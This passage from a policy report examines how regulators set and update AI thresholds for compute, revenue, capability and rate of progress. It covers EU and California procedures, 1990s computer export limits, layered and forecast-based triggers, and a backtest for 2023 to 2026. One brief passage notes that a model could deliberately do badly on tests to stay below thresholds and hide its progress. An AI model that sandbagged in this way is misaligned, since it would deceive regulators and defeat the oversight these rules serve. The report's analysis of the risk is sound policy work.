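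A test based on accumulated extra progress would treat both cases alike. It would trigger once a company was a year of baseline growth ahead of its old trend line. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic was 0.9 years ahead in October 2026.

### Why the baseline must stay fixed

If progress doubles in speed every year and the regulator compares each year with the one before, the ratio is always 2. A fivefold threshold then never triggers, even after five years, when progress is 32 times as fast as at the start. With a fixed baseline, the ratio reaches 8 after three years and the threshold triggers.

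The choice of baseline years then matters a great deal. Anthropic's policies up to early 2026 referred to 2018 to 2024, and OpenAI's refers to 2024 alone. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced 8 points a year before April 2024. With that baseline, Mythos Preview would have a ratio of 5.4 and would have crossed the threshold. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's version of the index uses different benchmarks, but it shows that lawmakers would have to write the baseline into the rule as a number or as exact dates.

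A company founded in 2025 has no baseline of its own. Anterola and colleagues mention using the industry's rate instead, but then a newcomer could trigger the test just by catching up. If a start-up's score rises from 120 to 155 in five months, it is rising at 84 points a year, six times the industry's rate, even if the start-up hasn't automated any research.

Any ratio of speeds faces a deeper objection. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about how fast AI improves require a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. For example, Fithian found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ECI points become easier to gain at higher scores, the index will show an acceleration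 that is partly an effect of the scale.

Anterola and colleagues reply in part that the slope of the ECI changes little when different benchmarks are used. That supports the calculation but doesn't show that the points are equal. Lewis's objection is strongest against a ratio close to the threshold, such as Anthropic's 1.9 against a threshold of 2. It matters less to regulators who only want to know how soon a score will reach a threshold on the same scale, because they need to know the rate in points but not what a point means.

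According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed a different measure for pacing development, its models' *perplexity* in pre-training, and published how this had fallen over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. It doesn't depend on a supply of hard tasks, but it leaves out what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to measure it on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

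### Whether the cause matters

All three company thresholds require AI to be at least a plausible cause of the acceleration. The cause doesn't affect the length of a safety margin, because the formula contains only the growth rate. Anterola and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a regulator should be able to act on speed alone, since the risks from hacking and biology also grow faster when AI progress speeds up.

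The cause does affect what happens next. Growth may return to its old rate if one unusually large training run produced the jump, but the acceleration can continue by itself if better models are helping to build still better ones.

Outsiders can look for clues, such as whether benchmarks of AI research have risen too or whether the company suddenly used more compute. METR had much better evidence, but Anthropic withheld much of it from publication because, McCandlish said, it would show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair concern, but withholding the evidence means that the public cannot check whether a threshold with a condition about causes has been met. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish indicators of how much AI speeds up its own development, which would help only if companies are willing to reveal those indicators.

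A simpler rule would require more frequent tests and reports whenever AI progress exceeds a set speed, whatever the cause. The regulator would then need to determine the cause only before imposing duties that concern automated research, such as human review of the changes models make to their successors.

### A test that looks backward

A rate test detects gains made before the newest model was available to help with research, so regulators get the warning late. Anterola and colleagues regard this lag as a reason for companies to accept their threshold, because a company that crosses it will probably go even faster with the new model.

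If a two-year margin starts when the acceleration does, three months at five times the baseline speed use up 15 months of it, and the remaining nine last less than eight weeks at that speed. A regulator that waits for a full year at double speed will have used the whole margin by the time the test triggers. Anthropic's wording avoids this in principle because the company can act on the rate it expects, but someone must be willing to make the forecast. thezvi notes that published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 and then 1.9 in about six weeks, and that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial speed-up.

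A threshold of 1.5 times the baseline over three months would leave about 13 months of the original 24. It would also produce false alarms. At 16.4 points a year, ordinary growth over three months is about 4 points, and the threshold would be about 6. One good release or a small error in the scores could make up the difference. False alarms are acceptable if crossing the threshold only leads to a review of the evidence and a new calculation of the other margins, but not if it stops a training run.

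## How thresholds are changed in law

A regulator can recalculate a safety margin in an afternoon, but changing the threshold in law takes much longer, and AI systems keep improving in the meantime. People have to notice that the threshold is out of date and study what should replace it, and the responsible authority has to decide. Other institutions usually get time to object before the new value takes effect.

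### What a slow update costs

Let D be the time from gathering the evidence to the day a new threshold takes effect, and R the time until the next update replaces it. By the end of that period, the evidence behind the threshold is D + R old. If the frontier doubles every T months, it has grown since then by a factor of:

drift = 2^((D + R)/T)

Suppose the delay D is nine months and the regulator issues a new threshold value every 12 months. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6-fold a year, so it doubles every five and a half months. Just before each update, the largest run is then about 14 times as big as it was when the regulator collected the evidence for the current value. With updates every six months, it is almost seven times as big. Even if the regulator could issue a new value every day, the largest run would still grow about threefold during the nine-month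 delay.

A regulator can compensate by setting the threshold according to forecast growth, and then only the forecast error matters. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends reviews twice a year. It calculates that a threshold has to allow for twofold growth to last through a six-month review period. That covers the review period, R, but not the delay, D. If other institutions have three months to object, the threshold has to allow for nine months of growth, or about threefold.

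### The EU's power to change its threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by *delegated act*, which changes details of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission says it could adjust the threshold, add further ones, or do both.

The article mentions two developments that might justify changing the threshold. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, so the Commission has to decide which matters more.

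Article 97 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure for changing thresholds by delegated act. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the delegated act, and then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the delegated act within three months, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also extend that period by another three months. If both say early that they won't object, the delegated act can take effect sooner.

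Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, though this would not cancel acts already in force. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either of them objects.

The last stage therefore normally takes three to six months. The earlier stages have no deadline, because the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

The Commission has quicker ways to correct individual mistakes. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Uuk reports that this panel has 60 independent experts, who may not have ties to AI providers. Designation lets the Commission regulate one efficient and dangerous model without imposing the same duties on hundreds of harmless ones.

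The Commission can also move the effective threshold by changing how developers count training compute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, and reinforcement learning makes up a fifth of the model's total. The total is then about 1.1 × 10^25, and the model exceeds the threshold only if the Commission's guidelines count reinforcement learning. This route is faster because guidelines don't have to go through the three-month objection period, but it gives Parliament and the Council less control.

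A third route is to change developers' duties instead of the threshold. The Act left many details to a code of practice, published in July 2025 after nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it. Uuk describes the code as a way to update what is expected of developers without amending the law. Updating the code does not extend those duties to models that the threshold misses.

### Two years of reviewing 10^25

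The EU began studying its compute threshold almost a year before the duties attached to it began to apply. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran a pool of outside experts together with the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The centre published the experts' six reports in October 2025, including the one by Erben and colleagues.

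Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think a compute threshold works best when it selects the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they expected 10^25 to catch too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They were very unsure how many models would exceed 10^25. Their forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. They also say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, so their advice risked going out of date before the Commission could act on it.

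They admit that the right threshold depends on its aim, which the Commission had not settled. The aim could be to learn about new abilities from the first models to have them, or to cover every model with a given ability. They prefer the first aim and would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would also bring in many old models. For abilities that spread to smaller models, they would rely on other rules.

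By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the question separate from its broader effort to simplify EU digital rules.

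In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Its top priority was procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines. It gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which made the compute threshold more important. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, despite calls from experts and governments to do so.

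The EU AI Act's threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the published text had the same figure on 3 September. Even if the Commission had adopted a new threshold that day, Parliament and the Council could have taken until early December to consider it, or until March 2027 with the extension. The fastest ordinary route would therefore have taken 27 months from the start of the expert study. The largest training runs would grow about 31-fold in that time if they grew 4.6-fold a year.

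A different change to the same law went much faster. The Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The proposal would delay duties for high-risk uses of AI, and the law firm Slaughter and May reported "intense lobbying" for that delay.

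This full legislative procedure had strong outside pressure and an approaching deadline behind it, although such procedures are supposed to be slower than delegated acts. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* reports that the pressure came partly from the United States, and that the Commission insisted its changes were minor. The threshold review also had supporters, but the Commission had no deadline for deciding on it. The Commission may also have been reluctant to relax another part of its own law for fear of seeming to dismantle it, though this is a guess about its motives.

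### California's yearly recommendation

The California Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on the definitions in the state's law, which contain the compute and revenue thresholds. The first is due by 1 January 2027, but the law sets no deadline for changing the thresholds.

Besides the three practical considerations (early notice, simplicity and checks by outsiders), the statute requires the department to consider comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If federal law adopts a definition, California's recommendation must align with it as far as the purpose of the state's law allows. A weaker federal definition, with a higher threshold, could therefore raise California's threshold, although the reference to the law's purpose gives the department some room to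 refuse.

The department accepted comments only until the end of May 2026, seven months before the report was due. Commenters on the definitions could not have known that OpenAI would classify Astra as Critical for hacking in September, or that METR would find faster progress at Anthropic in the autumn. The department can still use later evidence in its own assessment, and must assess "recent evidence and developments". But companies and critics will have had no formal chance to comment on that later evidence.

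As of August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed no filing under its entry for *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The entry lists a new report as due every January until at least 2039.

Whatever the department recommends, the legislature must pass a bill and the governor must sign it. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. By January 2028, comments from May 2026 would be 19 months old, and the department's next report would already be due. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would be 11 times as big as in May 2026.

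The same arithmetic is less alarming for the revenue threshold, because company revenues are easier to follow and legislators can see how many firms a new figure would cover. It is more alarming for ability, because time horizons would grow about 21-fold in 19 months if they doubled every 131 days. That is enough to go from models that handle half-day tasks to models that handle tasks of two working weeks.

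If California changed its revenue threshold, the matching thresholds in New York and Illinois would not change with it. If the three legislatures revise their thresholds in different years, a company could count as large in one state but not in another.

### The update clause in SB 1047

An earlier California bill would have let an agency change the threshold without a new vote. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, initially covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

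From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures by regulation and updated them every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and three experts on weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Members would have been barred from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

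SB 1047 also required the agency's definition to cover models that posed a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harm. One factor was the compute used to train models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable such harm. This instruction could have justified lowering the compute figure to cover a dangerous but efficient model, whereas California's current law calls for definitions that follow the frontier.

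In practice, the agency could hardly have done this, because the statute would still have required a cost of $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. At a 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 3.3 × 10^26 by January 2027. Lowering the compute figure to 10^25 would then bring in no new models, because any model trained with less than 3.3 × 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million. The $70 million estimate is optimistic, but even at twice that price the cost requirement would decide which models the law covered. The agency could therefore have used the compute figure only to narrow the law, by raising it.

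If the agency missed its deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force until the agency acted. A default like this avoids a gap in the law, but it also keeps an outdated threshold in place if the agency does nothing.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The bill that the legislature passed gave an agency the power to update its thresholds, although Arnold and Bernardo (2025) claim that the final draft had no update mechanism apart from inflation. They make this claim in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they sent to the group advising the governor. But they were right that such mechanisms easily drop out of legislation when nobody champions them. The 2025 law, for example, replaced the agency's power with a yearly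 report.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies certain safety duties to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and the government can change it by amending the decree, without a vote in the National Assembly.

### Limits on computer exports, 1996 to 2006

The United States has tried before to regulate a fast-growing technology with a threshold, which it had to keep raising. In the 1990s, it restricted exports of powerful computers because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials measured a computer's *composite theoretical performance*, calculated from its processors' specifications, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

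From January 1996, the rules divided countries into four groups. One group had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. Companies needed a licence to sell buyers in these countries any computer above 7,000 MTOPS, or above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military.

*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, had given the administration a method for choosing such limits. A limit should be above the performance of computers that are too small, cheap and common to control, and below the performance that important military uses require. If ordinary computers become powerful enough for those uses, no useful limit remains. The study forecast that computers of about 7,000 MTOPS would be beyond control by 1997.

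The method is sensible, but its inputs were open to dispute. In 1998, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the study lacked empirical evidence for its claim that such machines were uncontrollable. The GAO also complained that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them.

Congress had meanwhile added its own check, after it emerged in 1997 that the American company Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A defence law passed that November required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the middle group of countries, even to a civilian buyer. Officials then had 10 days to object. The president could raise this threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

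Computers soon exceeded these limits. In July 1999, President Clinton announced that the notification threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the waiting period delayed the change until January 2000. In the meantime, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that performed above 2,000 MTOPS, and advertised it as a machine the government classed as a weapon. In October 2000, Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days.

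The limit for civilian buyers in the same countries shows how uneven the updates were.

| Date | Licence limit for civilian buyers |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit did not change for three and a half years. The government then committed to reviewing it every six months, and raised it 27-fold in two and a half years. The scheduled reviews produced decisions, but by the later ones officials were basing the limit on what computer makers expected to sell soon. The GAO criticised the officials for paying too little attention to military uses, which the law also required them to consider.

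Meanwhile, the measure itself was failing. MTOPS rated single machines, but buyers could link many small computers, each below the limit, into a powerful system. In December 2000, the GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective for this reason. The government had changed the limit five times in the two and a half years to January 2002, but it did not replace MTOPS until April 2006, more than five years after the GAO's warning. The new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, counts calculations on high-precision numbers and weights them by processor type.

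Timing is harder for AI regulators. By the rule of thumb that computer performance doubles every 18 months, computers improved by about a quarter during a 180-day wait. If AI time horizons double every 131 days, they grow 2.6-fold in the same period. The direction of the change also matters. Waiting to raise an export limit was expensive for companies but kept the stricter rule in place, whereas waiting to lower an AI threshold would leave dangerous models without safeguards.

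### Speed, certainty and control

| Procedure | Study or comment | Decision | Objections or waiting period | Total | Growth in largest training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU review of 10^25 | 10 months | At least 14 months | At least 3 months | At least 27 months | At least 31× |
| California, if the legislature acts in 2027 | 7 months | About 9 months | About 3 months | 19 months | 11× |
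| EU Digital Omnibus, from proposal | Not counted | Under 8 months | 19 days | Just over 8 months | 2.8× |

Arnold and Bernardo name three obstacles to faster updates. Companies worry about sudden changes, legislators worry that an agency will extend the law far beyond what they intended, and agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to make the updates. The EU has dealt with much of the last problem, since the AI Office employs more than 125 people, but its experience shows that a capable agency may still not use its power to act.

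For the second worry, Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that limits what an agency may do. The clause might let the agency update a threshold only to cover the most advanced models in at least one field, or models that substantially increase a named risk. The wording can make a threshold easier to move in one direction than the other. Under the EU's law, thresholds should reflect the state of the art, so if the Commission lowered its threshold to catch efficient older models, a developer could argue that it had exceeded its power. A clause that covered a named risk as well as the frontier would let the agency raise or lower the threshold.

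Developers can plan for frequent changes if they know roughly what future thresholds will be. According to Erben and colleagues, training runs take two to six months, and regulators should avoid surprising a developer in the middle of one. They suggest publishing non-binding ranges for future thresholds, based on the growth of the largest runs. For example, if the threshold were 10^26 at the start of one year, the expected range for the next would be 4 to 5 × 10^26.

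Raising a threshold requires almost no notice, because it only removes duties. Lowering one imposes new duties, so companies have a fair claim to notice, but delay is dangerous in this case. A regulator could apply the simple duties, such as notification and basic tests, at once and allow six months for the more demanding ones. The regulator would then at least know which models to worry about while developers prepared.

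A review date is most useful if the authority has to make a decision by then. California's legislature can ignore every report it receives, and the Commission can postpone its review indefinitely. A law could instead require the regulator either to change the threshold or to publish its reasons for keeping it. Legislators could keep control through a short objection period. The EU's three-month period is tolerable, but it can be extended to six months, which is long enough for the largest training runs to more than double in size before the new threshold applies.

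An expiry clause would put more pressure on the regulator. Companies could gain by delaying the review if the threshold simply lapsed, but they would want the review to finish on time if the threshold fell back to a stricter value. Suppose a threshold of 10^26 reverted to 10^25 after 18 months unless the regulator confirmed it or chose another figure. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, reversion at the end of 2026 would raise the number of covered models from 24 to 77. This would give the regulator a strong incentive to decide, but if it missed the deadline because it was short of staff, it would then have about three times as many models to oversee.

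Adjusting a threshold automatically by formula removes the delay in updating it for ordinary growth. It would also reduce lobbying over routine increases, because companies would have to persuade legislators to change the formula itself. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might choose what to disclose to influence the threshold, and they see automatic adjustment as a complement to regular reviews.

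Some lobbying seeks a different measure rather than a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but asks for an optional alternative based on capabilities. This could make the rules more accurate, but it could also let each developer choose whichever test exempts its model, unless exceeding either threshold triggers the duties.

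The evidence used in a review can also favour a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues want reviewers to consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how far efficiency has advanced. The number of models is the easiest of these to measure, and its growth is an argument for raising the threshold. To balance this, a regulator could test a few of the strongest models just under the threshold before each review. If any of them has a dangerous ability, the regulator will have concrete evidence for lowering the threshold to weigh against the companies' complaints.

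## Combining thresholds, and how the designs would have performed from 2023 to 2026

A regulator can combine several thresholds. Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as a filter and capability thresholds to determine the safeguards. A regulator can add to this scheme an alert threshold to start preparation and a rate threshold to check the margins.

### How the layers fit together

Suppose a regulator wants strong safeguards in place before any model can break into a whole company network on its own. The first threshold is a filter, which a developer meets if it plans a training run above 10^25 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer must then notify the regulator and test its models every three months. If a model completes a third of the steps in a simulated attack, it reaches the alert threshold, and the developer starts building safeguards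 while outside experts examine the model. Once a model can complete the whole attack, the developer may not release it or use it internally without those safeguards. Meanwhile, the regulator tracks how fast models improve and recalculates the other distances if growth exceeds a set rate.

| Layer | What crossing it triggers | Weakness it covers | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on compute or spending | Notification and regular tests | Nobody can test every model | A dangerous model from a small, efficient developer |
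| Alert threshold | Closer examination and work on safeguards | Safeguards take longer to build than tests take to run | A jump past both the alert and the limit in one release |
| Capability threshold | Safeguards in force | Compute and spending indicate little about danger | An ability that no test covers or that a model hides |
| Rate threshold | A new calculation of every margin | Fixed distances last less time when growth speeds up | An acceleration too recent to show in the scores |

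The filter can use more than one measure. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones. Regulators can add models to their list after release based on the number of users, but this can't replace the early filter.

A law that combines two thresholds with "or" can catch many more dangerous models than one that combines them with "and". Suppose a compute filter and a spending filter each miss 20% of dangerous models, and the misses are unrelated. A law that applies when a developer crosses either threshold misses only 4% of dangerous models, while one that requires crossing both misses 36%. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies above both a compute and a revenue threshold. In practice the misses are related, because a start-up that trains a dangerous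 model cheaply will be below both thresholds. In the worst case, both filters miss the same 20% and the second adds nothing.

Errors also accumulate across layers. If the filter selects 90% of dangerous models, the alert test flags 90% of those, and the final test identifies 90% of the flagged models, only 73% end up with safeguards. A regulator can reduce this loss by letting models enter at a later stage, as the European Commission can when it designates a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

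The rate threshold changes the positions of the other thresholds. At 207 days per doubling, an alert threshold meant to give 12 months' warning of an 11.5-hour limit belongs at about 3.4 hours. If growth doubles in speed, that alert gives only six months' warning, and the regulator has to lower it to one hour to restore the full 12. If the best model is already at two hours when the regulator lowers the alert, preparation has to start at once, and the developer has less than nine months before the model reaches the limit.

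*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar mechanism for the findings of outside auditors. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The paper combines thorough periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. An approval based on a safety margin could likewise state the doubling time it assumes. Faster growth would then reopen the approval without a vote or a new investigation into whether the old number was reasonable.

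### Failures that the layers share

Three of the four layers depend on test scores, so a model that deliberately does badly on the tests can stay below the alert and capability thresholds and make progress look slower than it is. Saturation can also hide progress, because a rate threshold based on points could show a slowdown just as the test stops measuring improvement. The regulator needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on test scores, such as incident reports or checks on how much the company's own staff rely on the model.

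All four layers also depend on information from the developer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office needs access to companies, but that even with access it enforces the law partly against definitions the companies control. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help a regulator compare two companies that both report a result below the alert threshold, if one stopped testing after ten attempts and the other after a hundred.

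Outside audits can reduce the dependence on companies but not yet remove it. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Adding more thresholds will not help if they all use the same unchecked figures.

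### Triggers based on forecasts

An alert threshold at a fixed score gives less warning when growth speeds up. A forecast-based trigger fixes the length of the warning instead. The developer has to act as soon as the regulator expects a model to cross the limit within the lead time. If L is the lead time, the rule is:

act when T × log2(X/x) ≤ L

Here x is the current best, X the limit and T the latest estimate of the doubling time. Solving for x gives the level at which preparation has to begin:

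trigger level = X / 2^(L/T)

For a limit of 11.5 hours and a lead time of 12 months, the trigger level is 3.4 hours if the doubling time is 207 days, 1 hour 40 minutes if it is 131 days, and 40 minutes if it is 89 days. The law can fix the limit and the lead time and specify how the regulator should estimate the doubling time. The trigger level then falls when growth speeds up and rises when it slows, without an amendment.

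Re-estimating T each quarter, called *refitting* the trend, keeps the forecast from relying on an old growth rate. The regulator should also recalculate the crossing date whenever a new model sets a record, since a strong model could be released the day after the quarterly review. METR updates its public tracker when it has new measurements, not on a fixed schedule, so there may not always be new data to use. A law would therefore have to fund regular tests or require developers to provide them.

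The expected date of a crossing is very uncertain. METR's estimate of the doubling time is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. If doubling takes 107 days, preparation for the 11.5-hour limit should begin when the best model reaches 65 minutes, but if it takes 161 days, preparation can wait until 143 minutes. A regulator that relies on the expected date will be late about half the time. For severe risks, it would make more sense to act when the chance of a crossing within the lead time reaches, say, 10%.

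This caution causes more false alarms, so the regulator needs a rule for when developers can stop preparing. If preparation stopped whenever the forecast crossing moved from 12 months away to 13, developers might start and stop the same work every quarter. The regulator could instead let them pause costly work only after two successive forecasts put the crossing more than 18 months away. Cheap preparations, such as keeping a test team ready, could continue throughout.

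### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU already has most of the parts of a forecast-based trigger. Its code of practice is voluntary, but when a company signs it, the European Commission focuses enforcement on whether the company follows it. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for models with systemic risk, requires each signatory to adopt a safety framework. For the main risks, the framework must include *risk tiers*, measurable levels of danger defined by a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A signatory whose model reached the top tier, as OpenAI's Astra did for hacking under the company's own framework, would therefore have to add a higher one.

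Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and for people getting around the safeguards. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum size. Before releasing a model, the company has to describe its margin in a report to the AI Office and name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. This gives officials specific claims to question, though they have no number to enforce.

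The code also requires a company to forecast, for each risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Joint forecasts could limit the effect of one company's optimism, but they could also lead several companies to make the same error. METR (2025) published an example framework with a separate section for these estimates.

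A forecast does not trigger anything by itself, but another measure requires a company to act before proceeding if a risk is unacceptable or will foreseeably become unacceptable "soon". The code doesn't define "soon", so a company that expects to reach a higher tier in nine months but needs twelve to prepare could claim that nine months is not soon. If the AI Office interpreted the word as "within the time needed to build the safeguards", the two duties together would amount to a forecast-based trigger.

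The timing of reviews is a further weakness. A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, taking into account how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the hypothetical 11.5-hour threshold 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so a wrong forecast made at the start could have stood for that whole period with no scheduled review. The code does require an earlier review if a company has reason to believe its framework has become inadequate. It also requires lighter tests at set points, but the company chooses those points and can define them by time, training compute or stage of development.

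One part of the code moves with the frontier automatically. A model is exempt from the security duties if anyone can download a more capable one. Like the abandoned American export rule, this avoids requiring developers to guard a model when a better one is freely available. But a model can be worse overall and still better at one dangerous task, so the exemption is safe only if the comparison covers each risk separately.

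The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that a threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover too many. They recommended updating the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. A two-year cycle is slow for a field in which a two-year margin can run out in 11 months. They also observed that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI and working out the consequences, and called for a foresight unit to do this, which a regulator that depends on forecasts needs more than another threshold.

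Competition could also weaken the code's limits. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the signatories and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses on 17 July 2026. These let a company consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office insisted that companies use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Otherwise, the least careful company could raise the limit for everyone. The office also explained how data on the use of released models can help companies assess risks. The code asks signatories to make their best efforts to collect such data for their forecasts too.

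### A backtest from 2023 to 2026

A *backtest* applies a rule to past data to see how the rule would have performed. This one checks whether each rule would have given warning before Opus 4.6 crossed the 11.5-hour threshold on 5 February 2026. It applies the compute and revenue rules from 1 January 2023, and the time-horizon rules from 24 February 2025, when a legislature could have set the 11.5-hour threshold. The results are this report's own calculations from public estimates, not findings from a published study.

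| Design | First trigger | Time before the crossing | Models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^25 operations | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 35 months | About 30 by April 2025 |
| Fixed 10^26 operations | Grok-3, February 2025 | About 12 months | 2 by April 2025 |
| One-tenth of the largest run | GPT-4 at the latest, March 2023 | About 35 months | 11 in 2023, up to 31 in 2024 |
| $500 million revenue in the previous year | Google, from the first day | About 37 months | All models of covered companies, number unknown |
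| 11.5 hours, no forecast | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None | At least 2 by May 2026 |
| 11.5 hours, 12-month forecast at 207 days per doubling | GPT-5, August 2025 | 182 days | Same as above |
| 11.5 hours, 12-month forecast at 131 days per doubling | o3, April 2025 | 295 days | Same as above |

The first four rows show when a regulator could have started examining models, not when it would have known that a particular ability was coming. The fixed threshold of 10^25 would have given it almost three years of practice. But Kumar and Manning cite estimates of about 30 publicly available models above that threshold by April 2025, and the regulator could not have told from training compute which of them needed attention. A threshold of 10^26 would have limited the list to two models, but the regulator would have examined none for the first two years.

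The long-term forecast for the moving threshold is stable, but the threshold would not have risen at all during 2024, because the largest known run that year took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than the 5 × 10^25 of the year before. Smaller developers caught up in the meantime. The figure of 31 models comes from a simulation and is measured from the smaller 2024 run, so the true number above the threshold would probably have been somewhat lower. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, so it is unclear whether GPT-5, which triggers the 207-day forecast, would have exceeded the moving threshold after Grok-3 raised it.

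The revenue threshold would have covered Google from the start. It would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI when it released GPT-4, because OpenAI had begun selling ChatGPT subscriptions only a month earlier. The threshold would therefore have missed GPT-4, the most capable model of early 2023, while covering many companies with no frontier model. If the law had also required more than 10^26 operations, as California's does, no known developer would have met both conditions before February 2025.

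Only the forecast-based triggers warn about the ability itself. At 207 days per doubling, GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes puts the crossing 350 days away, just inside the 12-month window. The crossing came after 182 days, because growth was about twice as fast as the forecast assumed. That is slightly longer than the sum of the shortest lead-time estimates, which is five and a half months. Counting from o3 would have given 295 days, a more comfortable margin but still far less than the 20 months between Anthropic's first policy and the activation of its stronger protections.

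No trigger could have given the full 12 months, because Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold 346 days after the rule began. A regulator who assumed a doubling every 89 days would have come closest. That regulator would have expected the crossing only 314 days after the legislature set the threshold, so preparation would have begun on the first day.

### What a regulator could have known in 2025

The forecasts in the table use METR's scores from January 2026, which a regulator in 2025 did not have. METR's earlier set of tasks put GPT-5 at about 138 minutes, not 214. With the scores available at the time, the alarms come later:

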